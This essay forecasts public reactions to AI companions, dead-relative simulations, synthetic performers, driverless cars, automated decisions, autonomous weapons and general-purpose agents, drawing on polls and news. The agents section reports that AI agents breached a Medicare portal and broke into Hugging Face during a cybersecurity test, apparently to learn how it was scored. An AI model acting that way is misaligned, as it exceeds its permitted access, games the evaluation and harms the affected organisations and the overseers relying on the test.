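Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend on what the survey counts as use. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), based on a May survey by Elon University, classes 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users". This group includes anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including amusing themselves and asking for personal advice. Of the group, 20% had turned to a chatbot when lonely and 9% had used one for romantic chat, or about 5% and 2% of adult internet users. In a February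 survey of 5,119 adults by Pew Research Center (2026), one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support, and fewer said they used them for companionship.

Young people use AI companions more. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of the Poles. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) reports a similar share from an 11-country survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. Most respondents with a companion found it easier to confide in than some friends or relatives.

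The campaign group Common Sense Media reported in 2025 that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly, though it defined "AI companion" broadly.

### Children

The strongest objection to AI companions is that they harm children. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in 2025 after spending hours a day talking to ChatGPT. His family and others have sued, and Newsday reports that OpenAI and Google deny responsibility in such cases.

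Few moral questions about AI produce as much agreement as whether minors should have access to romantic or sexual chatbots. In a February 2025 poll of more than 2,000 registered voters for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, 82% agreed that the law should keep under-16s away from chatbots designed to form romantic or erotic relationships (MacKenzie, *Voters Alarmed by AI Chatbots’ Impacts, Polling Finds*). In an Institute for Family Studies poll, more than nine in ten voters opposed letting companies engage minors with sexualised chatbots. Among the youngest voters, 92% did, so the objection isn't confined to people who grew up without the technology.

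Legislators have moved quickly to regulate chatbots. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, according to Tech Policy Press. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes a second law, which the governor signed in September. It limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law.

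New York went further in October with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that the law bars companion chatbots from telling anyone under 18 that they are real people, have emotions or have an actual relationship with the user. It also bars them from flattering minors or encouraging secrecy. The state can seek damages or have the chatbot shut down. A policy analyst quoted by Levy warned that some of the terms are so vague that it is unclear where ordinary conversation ends.

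Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million in 2025, partly because the app had no effective age checks. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would require humanlike chatbots to remind users to take a break after two hours.

The signs conflict on this objection because a similar fear about IVF faded once researchers had evidence. This fear could fade too, since nobody knows much yet about the effects of companions. The Congressional Research Service warns in *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) that most of the evidence comes from short studies or from the companies themselves. In Gallup's survey, people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the loneliness came first. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper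 from a technology policy think tank, calls for parental controls and narrow safeguards instead of "moral panic".

Social media is a closer comparison than IVF, and it suggests the objection will last. Parents became more willing to restrict social media for children even as they got used to it themselves. Americans had used it for nearly twenty years when Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether sites should have to verify users' ages. Support rose from 71% in 2023 to 78% in 2026, while opposition barely changed, so the increase came from people who had been unsure. Pew Research Center's *Nearly 6 in 10 Americans support a social media ban* (2026) found that 56% favoured banning under-16s from the sites and 21% opposed it.

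If a pollster in 2030 repeats the 2025 question about under-16s, there is about an 85% chance that at least 75% of voters will still agree. It also looks likely that rules will settle the issue, because the new laws mostly regulate what a chatbot does with a child. Legis1, a site that tracks Congress, says more than ten states had chatbot laws by August 2026. There is perhaps a 70% chance that at least 25 states will have a law on companion chatbots and minors by the end of 2029, which can be checked in the National Conference of State Legislatures' database.

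A national ban on AI companions for minors is less likely, with about a 30% chance of being federal law by the end of 2028. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), a press release from the senator's office, announced that the Senate Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved a bill to impose one. But bills that committees approve unanimously often don't become law, and this one expires in January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it.

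### Adults in love with chatbots

People object to adult romance with a chatbot because they think it causes dependence, is cheating, or isn't a relationship at all. The Wheatley Institute, a research centre at Brigham Young University, makes the last objection. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* reports the institute's finding that about one in seven Americans aged 18 to 30 who are in a committed relationship also chat with an AI romantic companion. The institute calls these interactions "counterfeit" because, in its view, a relationship needs two parties who can give something to each other.

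Better technology can't easily answer this objection, though it may persuade some people that the machine does give something back. But two signs suggest the objection will fade. It resembles the complaint that IVF was unnatural, which most people dropped, and supporters of AI personas can make the simple argument from liberty that what an adult says to a chatbot in private is nobody else's business.

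Public opinion of AI romance was hostile in 2025 and 2026. In the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 61% of voters called it unacceptable for companies to offer romantic or erotic chatbots. Verasight's *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026) found that 92% of 1,000 adults were unlikely to consider an AI partner for themselves. Personal reluctance is a weaker objection, since people often accept choices in others that they wouldn't make themselves.

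Differences between age groups don't give the usual reason to expect attitudes to relax. Talker Research found that 27% of Gen Z adults (those born from about 1997) had had a flirtatious conversation with a chatbot, compared with 11% of all adults. But 36% of Gen Z also called it cheating, compared with 24% overall. Young people may take the possibility more seriously because they know somebody who does it. Either way, they are unlikely to carry a more relaxed view into middle age if they don't hold one now.

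Pornography is a useful comparison because it has been easy to get online for a generation, yet opinion of it has changed slowly. People argue about it in terms of harm and liberty. Opponents of romantic chatbots also have a strong argument from harm in deaths like that of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who killed himself after what his father's lawsuit describes as a romantic relationship with Google's Gemini. These points probably outweigh the IVF precedent. If somebody asks the 2025 question again by the end of 2030, there is about a 35% chance that fewer than half of voters will call such chatbots unacceptable.

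The complaint that companions pretend to care is partly about deception. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) says New York and Washington require a reminder every three hours that the user is talking to AI. But few users seem to need the reminder. Companion users in the Elon survey had all been asked about AI tools by name, and 36% agreed that AI "cares about my well-being". Another respondent wrote that AI didn't care about them but was "good at making me feel like it does". Disclosure will satisfy people who worry that users mistake a program for a person, but not those who think a convincing show of affection is wrong even when everyone knows a program is producing it.

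The fear that AI companions make people lonelier is most like Sousa's fear that recorded music would discourage amateurs from playing. His fear faded although he was partly right. A decline in friendship would be just as gradual, and each year fewer people would remember how things were before. But researchers now survey loneliness regularly, so this time there would at least be a record of the decline.

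### Simulations of dead relatives

A family can now give a company a dead person's messages and recordings and get a chatbot that writes or speaks like that person. Neuroscience News' *AI Rebirth* describes a study of more than 50 cases of AI recreating the dead, from concerts to private chatbots. The researchers call the practice "spectral labor" because the dead go on working for other people's profit, politics or comfort, often without having consented.

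In May 2025, an Arizona court watched an AI version of Christopher Pelkey forgive the driver who shot him dead in 2021. His sister had written the words, and the judge said he loved it. That August, the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed a simulation of Joaquin Oliver, a teenager killed in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. Oliver's parents had made it to campaign for gun control, but many viewers were appalled. In October, the actress Zelda Williams asked strangers to stop sending her AI videos of her father, Robin Williams.

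Relatives approved of the first two simulations, but people still criticized the second. So it matters how much weight people give to a family's permission compared with the dead person's own.

*Resurrection Consent* (De Gruyter, 2024) reports a survey experiment by the legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki. American adults read about a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident and whose friends consider paying a company to recreate her digitally. They rated how socially acceptable this was on a five-point scale without knowing what she had wanted. Iwasaki then told them, at random, either that she had agreed to it while alive or that she had refused, and asked them to rate it again.

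When she had agreed to the recreation, 58% of respondents found it acceptable, compared with only 3% when she had refused. The average ratings differed by about two points. Asking the same people twice probably made them pay more attention to the one fact that had changed, and Iwasaki had no comparison group whose information stayed the same. But a gap of 55 percentage points is too large to be mainly the result of asking people twice.

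In another survey using the same story, 11% found the recreation acceptable when nobody knew the woman's wishes, and 27% did when her parents had agreed. Parental permission therefore added 16 points, about a third of the 47-point gap between unknown wishes and her own consent. Laws on replicas of dead performers let heirs decide, but the heirs' permission would not have satisfied most of Iwasaki's respondents.

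The experiment also helps separate the objection about consent from the feeling that the recreation itself is ghoulish. Even with the woman's agreement, 42% of respondents didn't call the recreation acceptable. Some of these were neutral, so 42% is the upper limit on how many objected in this case because they found it ghoulish. In addition, 59% said they would not want to be recreated themselves, and only 17% would agree to it for their own child.

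AI recreations of the dead may seem less ghoulish as people get used to them. In Japanese surveys from 2021 to 2023, between 1% and 7% of respondents were willing to interact with an AI recreation of someone who had died. In February 2025, 30% to 40% of 1,000 Japanese respondents were receptive to AI images and videos of historical figures or their own ancestors, though fewer wanted to chat with an AI version of them. The questions were too different to show a trend. It is also easier to accept a recreation of a great-grandfather whom nobody living remembers than one of a daughter who died last year.

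If somebody repeats Iwasaki's experiment by the end of 2031, there is a 90% chance that acceptance of recreating a dead person will still be at least 40 percentage points higher when the person had consented than when they had refused. There is only about a 30% chance that more than a quarter of respondents will accept a recreation when they don't know what the dead person wanted.

The history of photography suggests that a rule will follow, but this seems doubtful for private people. California and New York protect the dead only if their name or likeness had commercial value. Abigail Roberson could sue the flour company herself, but the dead can't sue, and the relatives who might act for them are usually the customers. A rule would probably require a public dispute between relatives, such as a widow and a brother. There is about a 20% chance that, by the end of 2030, any American state will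 require a private person's own prior consent before a company sells a simulation of them. The text of the statute would be enough to resolve this forecast.

### Synthetic performers and influencers

In September 2025 Eline Van der Velden, a Dutch actress and producer, said at a film industry event in Zurich that talent agents were interested in Tilly Norwood, a young actress her company had made with AI. Emily Blunt, Whoopi Goldberg and other actors criticised the idea. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, said Norwood was a computer-generated character, not an actor. The union complained that the program behind her had learned from the work of countless performers without permission or payment, and that she had no life experience or emotion to draw on. Van der Velden replied that Norwood was a creative work and not a replacement for a human being.

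The union's complaints have different prospects. Terms on permission and payment can be written into a contract. The union's 2023 agreement with the film studios required producers to notify the union and bargain with it before using a synthetic performer in place of an actor. There is about a 90% chance that the main film and television contract in force at the end of 2030 will include this requirement or a stronger one.

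Audiences may still not defend actors' jobs. They quickly lost interest in the cinema orchestras, and the musicians' union got its fee by withholding labour the record companies needed. Actors can do the same only while studios need them. If synthetic performers become good enough to carry a film, the contract could remain in force but cover fewer and fewer productions.

The claim that a character without a life can't act is the same kind of objection Baudelaire made to photography. Few people have raised it against openly fictional performers. Lil Miquela, an influencer on Instagram since 2016, has advertised for Prada, and her followers know she is computer-generated. Readers of American *Vogue* reacted worse in the summer of 2025, when they noticed that the woman in a Guess advertisement was AI-generated, which the page disclosed in small print.

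The best figures come from music. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer and the pollster Ipsos reported a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries. Respondents listened to two AI-generated songs and one human one. Ninety-seven percent couldn't tell them apart, and 52% felt uncomfortable about not being able to. Eighty percent wanted services to label fully AI-generated music, and 45% of streaming users wanted to be able to filter it out. Deezer was already labelling such songs, so it had a commercial interest in the results.

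Since listeners can't hear the difference between AI and human music, improving the music won't satisfy those who want labels. Like Milli Vanilli's fans, they object to being deceived. In 2025, a band called the Velvet Sundown gathered around a million monthly listeners on Spotify before its makers admitted that they had used AI. The survey of 100 AI uses also suggests that people mind dishonesty more from organisations, so a record company that hides its use of AI may face stronger objections.

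Lawmakers have begun to require disclosure. Besides New York's rule for advertisers, the European Union's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to say so, with looser terms for plainly artistic work. If Deezer and Ipsos, or anyone else, repeat their survey question in 2030, there is about an 85% chance that at least 70% of respondents will still want labels on AI music.

It is much harder to forecast whether people will keep avoiding the music. The objection that a machine can't be an artist doesn't rest on nature or God, which suggests that it will last. But enjoying a labelled AI song doesn't obviously harm anyone, and the same objection to photographs eventually faded. Unlike photographs in galleries, though, AI songs were already arriving at Deezer by the tens of thousands a day in 2025, so even people who don't mind them may want to filter them out. There is about an even chance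 that the share of streaming users who want a filter will fall from 45% to below 35% by the end of 2030.

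## Forecasting reactions to AI agents

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless taxi that had made an illegal U-turn. They couldn't write a ticket, because the car had no driver to give it to. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send notices of traffic violations by driverless cars to the companies that run them.

People could object to a driverless car's illegal U-turn for two reasons. The first is that the car drove badly, which better software would fix. The second is that nobody was held responsible. Better software doesn't help much with that, because even a car that rarely breaks the law has no driver to hold responsible when it does. A law that makes the company responsible can help, so a rule will often settle this complaint. Some people would still object to a careful agent whose maker was liable for every mistake, because they think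 a person should make the decision. Their objection is the most likely to last.

A pollster could separate these objectors by asking them to suppose first that the agent makes fewer mistakes than a person, and then that a named company must pay for the agent's mistakes. Most polls on driverless cars instead measure whether people would feel comfortable riding in one.

### Driverless cars

The public met driverless cars before any other agent, and AAA, the American motoring organisation, has polled people about them for about a decade. Fear of riding in them has fallen since 2017, but not steadily. *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (Gajanan, 2017) reports that 78% of Americans were afraid to ride in one, the same as a year earlier. In a later pair of AAA surveys, described in *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*, the share who were afraid rose from 63% to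 71% after some widely reported crashes. By February 2025, 61% were afraid, 26% were unsure and 13% would trust the car, according to KQAK's *AAA: Drivers Still Wary of Self-Driving Cars*.

The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports another survey series, which used the same questions each year with licensed drivers who knew something about automation. Their comfort with robotaxis fell over the period, while their comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose. The most common worry was that the system would malfunction.

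San Franciscans, who see driverless cars every day, have by contrast become more accepting of them. *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), a report by the local campaign group GrowSF, compares two polls that asked voters whether driverless cars should be allowed to carry passengers in the city. Support rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, and strong opposition fell from 35% to 16%. This happened even though, between the two polls, a car run by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street and the state suspended the company's permit.

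In December 2025, a power cut stranded more than 1,500 Waymo cars at dark junctions and in traffic lanes, according to the SFCTA, the county's transport authority. Staff had to retrieve at least 63 by hand. Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars* describes a San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 voters taken after the power cut. Of those voters, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% were negative and 39% had mixed feelings. The Chronicle and GrowSF asked different questions, so we can't compare their polls to see whether the power cut reduced support for the cars, but the outage clearly didn't turn the city against them.

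Britons have had much less contact with driverless cars and are more hostile to them. When YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 British adults in January whether fully driverless cars should be allowed on the roads, 62% said no and 20% said yes. In another YouGov survey, 59% said they would not feel comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, from November 2026, found that Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities.

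### How much riding in one changes people's minds

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable riding in one than people who haven't. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports a February Pew survey in which 40% of riders would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026 and found that 72% of those who had ridden in a driverless car would be at least somewhat comfortable riding in one alone, compared with 21% of those who had not.

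Some of this gap must come from self-selection, since nervous people stay out of the cars. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 18.1% of people with graduate degrees had ridden in one, compared with 3.1% of people with some college education. The share was 12.8% among those aged 25 to 44 and 1.1% among those aged 65 or over. Younger and better-educated people were also more comfortable with the cars in general. But people also take a first ride for reasons other than enthusiasm. Chinese passengers interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) mentioned a friend's suggestion and the price as well as curiosity. One paid seven or eight yuan for a trip that would have cost about 30 in a taxi.

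Researchers can reduce the problem by questioning the same people before and after a ride. Feys, Rombaut and Vanhaverbeke (2021) did this with 27 people in a partly automated car and found that the ride improved their attitudes. *Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians* (2023) describes a similar test with 161 people on an automated shuttle. Those with high incomes or long commutes at first doubted the shuttle's comfort but warmed to it after a smooth ride, while abrupt braking worsened attitudes. People who volunteer for such tests are probably more open-minded than most, so the studies show that a good ride can change minds, but not how many people it would persuade.

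Comparing places is another way to avoid self-selection, because few people choose a city for its robotaxis. According to InsideEVs, about 30% of parents in areas that Waymo serves would let their children ride in a robotaxi, compared with 12% elsewhere. Among women, 56% in those areas worried more about the technology than about harassment or assault by a human driver, compared with 69% elsewhere. These gaps of 13 to 18 points are much smaller than the 51-point gap between riders and non-riders. The questions differ too much to subtract one gap from another, and Waymo chose cities that were likely to welcome it, but as a rough guess, self-selection accounts for at least half of the 51-point gap.

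Riding in driverless cars could not yet have moved national opinion much, even if none of the 51-point gap between riders and non-riders came from self-selection. Only 7% of the people in Batur and Pendyala's survey had ridden in one, so riding could have added at most about 3.6 points (7% of 51) to the national figure. For half of Americans to be comfortable riding alone, about 57% would need to have ridden in one, if nothing else changed. There is about a 20% chance that a repeat of the survey will find at least half of adults comfortable by the end of 2030. In San Francisco, where exposure has already had its effect, there is about an 85% chance that a majority of voters will still support driverless passenger service if GrowSF's question is asked again by the end of 2029.

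### What riders still want

Two of the attitudes Batur and Pendyala measured were as common among people who had ridden in a self-driving car as among those who had not. Three in four Americans wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and three in four wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport. The lack of difference is more striking because riders chose to ride, and people that keen might have been expected to want less supervision. If someone repeats the question by the end of 2030, there is about an 80% chance that at least 65% will still want to be able to take manual control.

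Distrust also persists when people are promised perfect performance. Hawkins's *Most people still don’t want anything to do with robotaxis* and hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* describe a March 2026 survey of 2,081 Americans. Given a choice between a human driver and a robotaxi described as "100 percent safe", 56% chose the driver and 12% chose the robotaxi. One in three would refuse a robotaxi at any price. Some of them presumably didn't believe the promise, like many opponents of GM food. Others may like having a driver, which isn't a moral objection.

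Where people accept the cars, they often attach conditions. Texans in a June 2026 poll supported self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies (Ardary, 2026, *Poll: Texans support autonomous vehicles, but want stronger safety standards*). Torontonians would let Waymo test its cars only with a human at the wheel (Wilson, 2026, *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*). Minneapolis's council took up an ordinance, criticised by the mayor, to require human monitors in driverless taxis (MPR News, 2026, *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday*). San Diego's transport officials asked for more local control after a ban on Waymo's cars on California freeways and an incident at a trolley station (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

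Holding the company responsible for a driverless car seems a more stable rule than requiring a person inside to monitor it. A monitor costs about as much as a driver, which removes most of the reason for having a driverless car. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the company behind an approved car legally responsible for how it drives.

Neither rule helps people who drive for a living. In a 2021 survey reported by HealthDay's *Most Americans Say They Don't Trust Driverless Cars* (2026), about 85% of Americans expected the cars to cause job losses. Job losses are also Britons' greatest fear about the cars, according to Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*. But in a June 2026 survey published on the London Datastore, only 25% of Londoners named job losses, while 48% worried about how the cars would handle unexpected situations. The London survey asked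 about using the vehicles, which probably made people think less about drivers.

Cinema musicians lost their jobs despite public sympathy. Drivers have more leverage because driverless cars need a state's permission. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how a union representing more than 70,000 app drivers persuaded the governor's office to drop a provision that would have legalised driverless ride services. Massachusetts has about an even chance of allowing paid driverless rides by the end of 2029.

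### Decisions about people

The objection to letting a machine judge a person became law long before most people had encountered a machine that could. In 1978 France barred its courts from basing any judgment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile. The European Union took up the idea in 1995, and its data protection law, in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The law allows exceptions for contracts, consent and national legislation, but people can still demand human review under the first two. In 2023 the EU's highest court applied the rule to a German agency that calculated credit scores but did not make the lending decisions, because lenders relied heavily on the scores.

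American law is patchier. Lenders must tell people why they were refused credit, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Wisconsin's Supreme Court held in 2016 that a judge could consult a commercial risk score when sentencing Eric Loomis, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. From January 2027, companies covered by California's privacy rules must let people opt out of automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, with some exceptions. One exception is for companies that let people appeal to a human reviewer.

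When Pew asked in late 2022, 71% of Americans opposed letting AI make the final decision on whom to hire, and 7% were in favour. Opposition to AI that only reviewed applications was much lower. If somebody repeats the question about final decisions by the end of 2030, there is about an 85% chance that a majority will still be opposed.

The type of decision matters too. *Why (Not) Use AI?* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) reports results by job from the survey in which people said what would reverse their judgment. Fifty-eight of 100 people thought somebody should develop an AI that interviews applicants and decides who qualifies for government benefits, compared with 38 for an AI primary school teacher. Deciding who gets benefits has greater consequences than most lessons, but it consists largely of applying rules.

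Experiments on moral rules support the same conclusion. Earlier research had found people reluctant to let AI make moral decisions. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) tested AI in a narrower role, checking that a company follows moral rules somebody else has already set. In one experiment, 259 people read about an athletic shoe maker that wanted to keep its suppliers ethical. Half read that an AI system did the checking, and half read that an executive did. Those who read about the AI were slightly more willing to buy the shoes (4.88 versus 4.53 on a seven-point scale).

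The difference was larger for a bank, at 5.24 for the AI and 4.21 for the executive. Participants also suspected the AI less of ulterior motives (3.02 compared with 4.36), which statistically accounted for part of its advantage. Even when told that the checker had previously put profit ahead of ethics, participants suspected the AI a little less than the human. But they always read that the company paid its executives according to profit, so an independent human inspector might have done as well as the AI.

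In *Social Status and the Moral Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, Schenk, Müller and Keiser (2024) found the usual preference for people. Their 578 participants judged it less acceptable for AI than for a person to do tasks such as diagnosing cancer, though they found AI more acceptable in a high-status organisation than in a low-status one. They rated AI no differently from an ordinary computer program, so they don't seem to have been reacting to the novelty of AI.

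Together these results suggest that people will accept AI that applies rules to them sooner than AI that makes judgment calls about them, and that they will want a person to appeal to in both cases. There is about a 90% chance that at the end of 2030 EU law will still give people a right to human review of at least some fully automated decisions. There is less than a 5% chance that any American state will let an AI pass a criminal sentence without a judge by then.

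### Weapons

*Beyond Killer Robots* tested whether moral opposition to killer robots extends to other military uses of AI. In January 2026, Ipsos surveyed a thousand people in each of nine countries for the paper, asking them to rate how appropriate six uses were. Three involved no killing, such as analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and running a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

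The last was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the midpoint of the seven-point scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89. People who agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were about as favourable to the six uses taken together as other people. A one-standard-deviation rise in this principled opposition went with only 0.02 standard deviations less support for the six uses, which could easily be chance, but with 0.17 less support for the fully autonomous system alone. Principled opponents were, if anything, very slightly more favourable to the three non-lethal uses.

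So the moral objection is real but limited to one use, which suggests it will last. It also has standing organisations behind it, including the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that has lobbied governments since 2013. More accurate weapons won't satisfy people who think no machine should decide to kill. They also don't fix what legal scholars call a responsibility gap, in which it is hard to say whether the commander, programmer or manufacturer should answer for a wrongful death.

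Support can still grow if people feel threatened. Respondents who saw AI as more dangerous were more favourable to military AI, perhaps because they expected rival countries to build it. If the survey is repeated by the end of 2030, there is about a 90% chance that the fully autonomous system will still be the least popular use in at least eight of the nine countries. Moral objections to weapons can last for decades without binding the governments that own them, and there is only about a 5% chance that the United States, China or Russia will have ratified a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons by then.

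### General-purpose agents

General-purpose agents, which can use a computer to do almost any task, are too recent to have a long polling record. *Autonomous vehicles*, from the market research firm GWI, reports that in 2025, 26% of people who had heard of AI agents were comfortable with letting them act on their behalf. Discomfort with agents seems to come mostly from unfamiliarity and doubts about performance, and both should weaken as people hand over small jobs and see them done. If GWI asks again by the end of 2029, there is about a 75% chance that the share who are comfortable will be above 40%.

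In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian portal for Medicare data, and the government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents took part and that their actions seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

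General opinion of AI improved between September and October in Navigator Research's polls. Those polls asked about AI as a whole, so they could have missed a change in how people see agents, and most of the public may not have followed the story. The break-ins had no victim people could picture, unlike the flour company's treatment of Abigail Roberson.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, arguing that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). This claim is about who is responsible for an agent's acts, and it would still apply if agents misbehaved only once in a million tasks. There is about a 65% chance that by the end of 2029 the case will have ended in a judgment or settlement that makes OpenAI pay money or accept binding conditions.

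The incidents may also weaken the belief that AI has no ulterior motives. Participants in Nyilasy and colleagues' study trusted AI to check rules because they held that belief, and an agent that breaks into a computer to learn how it will be marked does not seem impartial. There is still about a 60% chance that a repeat of the bank experiment by the end of 2030 would find people rating the AI above the executive, because the comparison is with executives, whose motives are not improving.

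In November, leaders of AI companies argued about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to much more capable AI systems. Axios' *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over such power and in many cases should, and quoted earlier remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI both said publicly that humans should stay in charge, though neither named Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

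In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, though Axios stood by its story. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car.

All three executives sell agents and had commercial reasons to reassure people. Even so, none publicly argued for handing over power, and an opinion rarely spreads when no prominent person defends it. Amodei's distinction also resembles the one the public draws between letting AI drive and letting it judge, kill or govern. If a national pollster asks Americans before 2030 whether an AI should be able to make final government decisions that no human can overrule, there is about a 90% chance that a majority will say no.

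### Incidents that would change these forecasts

A single fatal crash probably wouldn't change opinion of driverless cars for long. Fear rose by eight points after the crashes AAA mentioned but later declined. A fleet-wide failure would be different because thousands of cars run the same software. If hackers or a faulty update made hundreds of them crash on one day, the chance that San Franciscans would still support the service in 2029 should drop from 85% to about 50%.

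The most important incident involving agents would be one with a sympathetic victim and no remedy. Suppose an agent empties a retired man's savings account, and a court finds no fault with the bank, the developer or the man's instructions. New York's legislature acted within a year of Roberson's defeat, and a case like this could lead to a liability law about as quickly. That law would make people more willing to delegate to agents, because someone would have to compensate them for such losses.

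The reverse could happen if human control visibly caused a disaster. If a safety driver seized the wheel from a car that was about to stop in time, or an officer overruled a system that had correctly identified a target as a school, the demand for a human in charge would weaken somewhat. The forecast for manual control should then fall from 80% to perhaps 60%. The forecast for weapons should hardly change, since people who think a machine must never decide to kill already know that soldiers make mistakes.
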